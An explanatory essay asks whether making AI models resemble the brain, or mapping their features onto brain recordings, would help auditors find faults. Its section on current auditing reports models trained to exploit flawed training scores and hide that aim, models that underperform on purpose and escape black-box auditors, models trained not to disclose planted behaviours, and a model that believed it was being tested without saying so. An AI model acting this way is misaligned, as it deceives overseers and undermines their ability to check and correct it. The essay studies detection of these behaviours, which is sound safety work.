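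The Aristotelian version predicts a more limited resemblance. A capable model and a person would both place a terrier near other terriers, but they could disagree about whether animals are closer to plants or to vehicles. In the six-model comparison, agreement with people about broad categories was associated with readable features, while agreement about fine distinctions was not. The convergence that survives the correction may therefore be the kind less useful to auditors. This is a guess, since Gröger and colleagues compared models with one another and not with people.

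Researchers could test both predictions with existing brain recordings. They would count the nearest neighbours each model shares with the brain, use shuffled data to correct for chance matches, and check whether the corrected count rises with the model's ability. They would also need to include much stronger models, since none of these studies reports results for a frontier language model released in 2026. Outside researchers can't run the comparison on a model whose developer keeps its internal activity private.

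## Could brain similarity serve as a tool of oversight?

Brain similarity could serve as a score for choosing between models, a target in training, or a map for labelling features. A hospital might buy whichever skin-cancer program has the higher brain score. A developer might train a program to match brain recordings, hoping to make it easier to inspect. An auditor might label a feature as face-related because it matches a face area in the brain. Each use needs its own evidence, and a failure in one wouldn't rule out the others.

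### What proponents expect from brain data

Mineault and colleagues make the fullest case for using neuroscience in AI safety, in a roadmap that covers eight proposals. They sort most of the proposals using DeepMind's 2018 framework of robustness (a system copes safely with unexpected inputs), specification (it does what people intended) and assurance (people can verify this). They list training AI on brain data under specification and robustness, and a separate proposal, using neuroscience's methods for interpretability, under assurance. So they mainly expect brain data to make models better behaved rather than easier to inspect.

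Mineault and colleagues base their argument on process supervision, which trains a model on how someone reached an answer as well as on the answer. Suppose two drivers brake at the same moment, one because a child has stepped into the road and the other because the car in front has slowed down. A model trained only on their braking can't tell the two reasons apart, but a model also trained on recordings of their brains might. They think such data could help most with skills that people can't easily explain, and with mental states that behaviour can hide, such as intent, malice or sycophancy.

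If training on brain data worked, an auditor would have fewer faults to find. Somebody would still have to check that it had worked, and the training would make that check easier only if it also made the model's features more readable. Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that such training helps with a problem directly relevant to safety. They suggest that the experiment with moral judgments may have failed because it had too little data.

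People are also an imperfect model for safe AI. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own group and are easy to manipulate, so they recommend copying selected strengths, such as robust perception and cooperation. But a brain score rises with any match to the recordings, whether or not the match reflects one of those strengths.

### Borrowing methods from neuroscience

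Auditors can use neuroscience's methods on a model that doesn't resemble a brain. For example, neuroscientists show an animal edges at many angles and plot how strongly a neuron responds to each one as a tuning curve. Researchers did much the same with the curve detectors in an image classifier, which had learned from labelled photographs rather than brain data. They found images that strongly activated the units, then tested the units on artificial curves that varied in orientation and tightness. Finally, they built a small circuit with hand-set weights that reproduced the main findings.

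In some ways the methods work better on artificial networks than on brains, because researchers can read every unit without noise, try any input, and delete or replace any part of the network. Mineault and colleagues point out that much of neuroscience's toolkit exists to cope with noisy and incomplete recordings, which AI researchers don't face. They suspect that AI interpretability may already have absorbed many of the useful ideas.

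They do suggest one way that resembling a brain could help. Artificial networks seem to pack their features together more densely than brains do, and the brain's division into specialised areas may make it easier to interpret. They therefore recommend making models transparent by design by building them to be modular, sparse or arranged in space. This is a reasonable idea, but a developer could follow it without any brain recordings. Testing directly whether people can understand the resulting model would then be a much better check than a high brain score.

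### Choosing between models

For a brain score to help the hospital choose a program, it would have to predict how often audits succeed on programs of that kind. Nobody has measured this relationship. Suppose the correlation were 0.5 and both quantities followed a bell curve. The program with the higher score would then be the easier one to audit with a probability of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.5)}{\pi} = 0.67$$

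That is better than chance, but the hospital could measure readability directly by paying participants about $120 per model to do the clicking task. A brain score would be worth having only if it were even cheaper or measured something the clicking task misses.

The hospital would also have to choose a measure of similarity, and the choice could decide which program ranks first. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared several kinds of artificial network with recordings from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Different measures ranked different networks as most like the monkeys' brains, and gave conflicting results on whether most of the networks matched the recordings well. A company selling a skin-cancer program could report whichever measure favoured its product.

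Even an agreed measure might not distinguish between the programs a hospital would consider, because brain scores tend to level off among capable models. The higher-scoring program could also contain more units with no counterpart in the brain. If hospitals started buying programs based on brain scores, developers would have a reason to raise the scores in whatever way was easiest.

### What happens when a score becomes the target

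Cloos and colleagues tested how high a similarity score can go without the information it is supposed to reflect. They started with a table of random numbers, not produced by any model, that was the same size as a set of monkey recordings. They then adjusted the numbers in small steps that each raised the table's similarity score with the recordings, and stopped when the score was close to its maximum of 1.

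Along the way, they trained a simple classifier to extract task information from the table, such as whether the monkey was supposed to attend to colour or motion. If a high score guaranteed shared information, the classifier should have done as well on the artificial data as on the real recordings once the score was close to 1.

With recordings from the frontal eye field, which helps control eye movements, CKA and ordinary linear regression gave scores close to 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real data. Ridge regression had the same problem at some penalty strengths, even though Cloos and colleagues tested it on held-out experimental conditions.

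They repeated the experiment with five sets of recordings and found no score that was high enough for all of them. On one dataset, the artificial data carried most of the task information once it scored about 0.5 on angular Procrustes, a measure that rotates one set of activity to line up with the other. On another, the score had to be more than 0.8. A regulator therefore couldn't set one pass mark for every brain area and every measure.

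The failures arise partly because some measures give little weight to patterns that vary only slightly. Any set of recordings can be split into components, which are patterns of activity sorted by how much they vary. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens when one component, $k$, turns into noise while the rest stay the same. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$, the scores fall from 1 to roughly

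$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i \neq k} \lambda_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where NBS, normalized Bures similarity, is a close relative of CKA that doesn't square the variances.

Suppose that 90% of the variance reflects how bright a picture is and the other 10% reflects whether it contains a ruler. A model that gets brightness right and represents nothing about rulers would have a CKA of 0.81/0.82, or 0.99. Its NBS would be 0.90. Angular Procrustes can be calculated from NBS as

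$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\text{NBS})$$

which gives 0.71. Training that aimed for a high CKA could therefore gain only 0.01 by getting the rulers right, while training that aimed for a high angular Procrustes score could gain 0.29.

A real network is more constrained than a table of numbers because it has to compute its activity from pictures. When Dapello and colleagues trained CORnet-S on recordings from IT cortex, the match held for new animals and images, which is hard to explain if the match was empty. In some of the experiments by Cloos and colleagues, the artificial data encoded the task information more clearly than the recordings did. So training towards a brain score can produce an empty match, but nobody knows how often it does.

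A developer could guard against this by training with one measure and testing with another, on recordings from animals not used in training. Angular Procrustes looks like a better test than CKA because, on the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

### Is there enough brain data?

Brain recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for a long time, at least tens of hours each and ideally hundreds. The Courtois NeuroMod project, for instance, recorded people as they watched about 50 hours of the sitcom *Friends*. Before anyone collects much more, they argue, brain data should either reveal something that behaviour can't or provide more information per dollar. They gathered estimates of how much information different sources provide:

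| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Many other kinds of visible behaviour | at most about 10 |
| Electrodes in or on the brain, decoding speech | 8.69 to 13.33 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 |
| Scalp electrodes (EEG), spelling | 1.31 |
| Infrared light through the skull, choosing among three options | 0.078 |

fMRI comes close to the rate for behaviour, but it needs a dedicated room, technicians and refrigerants for the magnet, whereas behaviour is cheap to collect online.

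These rates may also be a poor guide to how useful the data is for training. They mostly describe how quickly a computer can recover what people saw, heard or were trying to say. If someone in a scanner listens to a story, the researchers already have its text, so recovering the words from the scan gives them nothing new. Process supervision needs information that is in neither the story nor the person's behaviour, and the table doesn't measure that.

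The kind of information may matter more than the amount. Each of the roughly 20,000 triplets in NIGHTS provides at most one bit, so the dataset contains at most about 20,000 bits. An fMRI scanner collecting 6.95 bits per second would gather that many in 48 minutes. Yet training on NIGHTS made DINOv2's features much easier to locate, and training on brain recordings of any length is not known to have done that.

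Large language models might need far more brain data than vision models, and the supply is growing slowly. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues estimated that the capacity to record from neurons doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. At those rates, over five years, electrode capacity would roughly double and imaging capacity would grow about ninefold, while AI computing power would grow between 64-fold and 1,000-fold.

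Researchers could add to the recordings by training a network, which Mineault and colleagues call a sensory digital twin, to predict how neurons respond to any picture. The twin could then generate as many artificial recordings as a developer wanted, much as AligNet's teacher generates artificial judgments. But where the twin's predictions are wrong, a model trained on them would become more like the twin than like a brain.

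### Who would pay for a less capable model?

Some training on human data has made models less accurate, and the people harmed by the lost accuracy aren't always the ones who benefit from easier audits. If a skin-cancer program lost as much accuracy as DINOv2 did when tuned on NIGHTS, it would misclassify about 70 more moles in every 1,000. Today's patients would face those extra errors, while easier audits would help people whom an undetected fault would otherwise have harmed.

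Developers would have little reason to make a model less accurate on their own just to make it easier to audit, because they could lose customers to a company that didn't. A regulator could require every company to do it, but would first need good evidence that audits improve enough to justify the extra mistakes.

To avoid losing accuracy, a developer could deploy the original model and tune a copy just for inspection. But the copy is a different network. If tuning removed the ruler feature, an auditor could find nothing wrong with the copy while the original went on misreading moles. Methods that preserve accuracy are more promising. A loss isn't inevitable, since AligNet often improved accuracy and brain-tuning improved some speech models.

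### Using the brain as a map

Labelling features with a brain map doesn't require changing the model, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But it requires recordings of the mental states that auditors care about, and few exist for states such as deception. Mineault and colleagues suggest recording people while they play complex games that involve ethics, cooperation and working out what others think. Their examples include Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances, and poker.

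Such recordings would be hard to interpret. A poker player who bluffs is also tense, concentrating hard and thinking about money. If a language-model feature matched the player's brain activity, the match could be related to any of these. Researchers would need to compare bluffs with honest bets of the same size, so that the tension and the stakes were similar. Even then, the map might only narrow a feature down to a broad topic, as it did in the studies of people listening to stories.

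A brain map could be more useful for checking a label that came from another method. Language models sometimes invent details when they describe another model's activity, and two language models may make the same errors. Brain recordings are also imperfect, but for different reasons. If a language model's description and a brain map both linked a feature to reasoning about other people's beliefs, an auditor could be more confident in the label than if two language models had agreed on it.

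### Byrnes on drives and learned content

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, also wants to use neuroscience for AI safety, but he is preparing for the possibility that someone will build an AI that works like the human brain. He doesn't recommend building one. *Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in 2026, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and learns from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reflexes. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety"*, all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these innate drives.

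Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm is much simpler than what it learns. Many programmers can train an image classifier, but nobody can explain step by step how its millions of learned weights recognise a fish. An adult's brain has been learning for about a billion seconds, so Byrnes expects its contents to be even harder to explain. People could therefore build a brain-like AI long before they understood how an adult performs a particular mental task. Byrnes prefers to study the learning algorithms, and above all the drives that produce social behaviour, hoping that developers could build improved versions of these drives into an AI.

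If Byrnes is right, the usual brain scores compare models with the wrong part of the brain for oversight. IT cortex and the language network both belong to the Learning Subsystem, so a high score would mean that a model resembles something too complex to read. We would also learn little from the score about what the model is trying to do. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI with a carelessly chosen reward function to be indifferent to human welfare, even if its vision closely resembled ours.

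An auditor only needs to find the part of a model that causes harm, not explain everything the model has learned, so the argument is less of a problem for audits than it first appears. People can understand some learned features even though they can't understand the whole network. For example, they can locate many of DINOv2's features without knowing how it recognises a fish.

Studying the drives is no easier, at least for now. Mineault and colleagues call Byrnes's series a valuable synthesis, but they describe serious obstacles to working out what the brain rewards. Human rewards seem to depend on context and change over time. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the most promising methods, infers goals from behavior but works only on small problems. Data on innate rewards is also limited, and some of the best comes from songbirds and fruit flies.

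### What auditors use now

Auditors often practise on models with planted faults, because the organisers know what there is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two such exercises from 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its training was scored, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found it. In the other exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who had access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

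Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so AuditBench uses AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Its results suggest that how a fault gets into a model can matter as much as the auditor's tools. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models a behaviour with example conversations and others with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then gave the models either milder or stronger training against disclosing the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the milder training, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

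Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three or four points on average on models with the stronger training. One reason is that a tool can distract an agent. Sheshadri and colleagues steered the models' activity toward honesty, which often made the models report faults they didn't have. Agents followed these false leads, and success fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for ordinary chat. A brain map could easily do the same if it linked harmless features to brain areas with alarming reputations.

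Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have already helped with a real audit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The translations revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods. Mineault and colleagues hoped brain data would reveal similar mental states that behaviour hides, but this audit used no brain recordings.

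Anthropic is now putting more effort into this kind of work. In a December 2026 statement of his team's priorities, Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on explaining networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't write down and finding out why a model misbehaved. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text translation, although Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

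Both teams want to judge methods by whether they solve practical problems. No published audit appears to have used brain similarity, so it has no record to judge. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, none of which involved brain data.

### Testing whether brain similarity helps auditors

A direct test would give auditors models that differ only in brain similarity, plant the same fault in each, and count how often the auditors find it. Vision is the best place to start because its brain recordings are more detailed. Researchers would make three kinds of copies of one open model: some trained on recordings from IT cortex, some trained the same way on shuffled recordings, and some with no extra brain training. They would need many copies of each kind, trained with different random seeds, so that the result didn't depend on one unusual network.

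All the copies should be about equally accurate, since a weaker model might be easier to audit just because it contains less. The researchers would also have to confirm that the copies trained on real recordings had become more brain-like. This test should use new images and new animals, and should predict brain activity from the model as well as the model's activity from the brain. The project on moral judgments failed at this step.

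Next, they would train every copy to call a mole cancerous whenever a ruler is visible. They would have to check that the fault appeared equally often in every copy, because auditors are more likely to notice a more frequent fault. They would then measure brain similarity again in case this training had changed it.

The ruler shouldn't be the only planted fault. Another could be reliance on a pixel pattern too faint for people to see. If brain-like models are easier to audit because their features make sense to people, the advantage should be larger for the ruler than for the pixels. Some copies should have no planted fault, to show how often auditors raise false alarms. AuditBench lets an agent submit ten guesses and counts the run as a success if any is right, so it doesn't penalize wrong guesses.

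The auditors wouldn't know which kind of copy they had. Half of them would see only pictures and the model's answers, and the other half would also see its SAE features. The results might look like this:

| Invented success rates | Pictures and answers only | With SAE features as well |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 30% | 55% |
| Shuffled recordings | 30% | 40% |
| No brain training | 30% | 38% |

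Here, seeing the features adds 25 points for the copies trained on real recordings and 10 for those trained on shuffled ones. The 15-point difference would be the benefit of brain similarity. If the copies trained on real recordings had scored 15 points higher in both columns, the fault would probably have been easier to spot in their answers, and their features might be no more readable than the others'.

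To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 40%, each group would need about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.55 \times 0.45 + 0.40 \times 0.60)}{0.15^2} \approx 170$$

independent audits. But repeated audits of one copy aren't independent, because some copies will be easier than others. If audits of the same copy correlate at 0.3 and each copy goes through 16 audits, the total has to be 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5 times as large. That makes about 935 audits, spread over nearly 60 copies of each kind. Planting matching faults across the three groups and comparing like with like would reduce this number.

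An experiment of that size would be very expensive with human auditors, but AI agents could do most of it. AuditBench already ran 896 audits with each set of tools. People could then repeat some of the agents' audits, since people and agents may find different features readable.

A language version could reuse AuditBench's planted behaviours. It should plant each one with both documents and conversations, because a result from one method may not hold for the other. It should also give every group of auditors text-translation tools. If the auditors then found these behaviours equally often in all the models, developers would have little reason to pay for the brain recordings.
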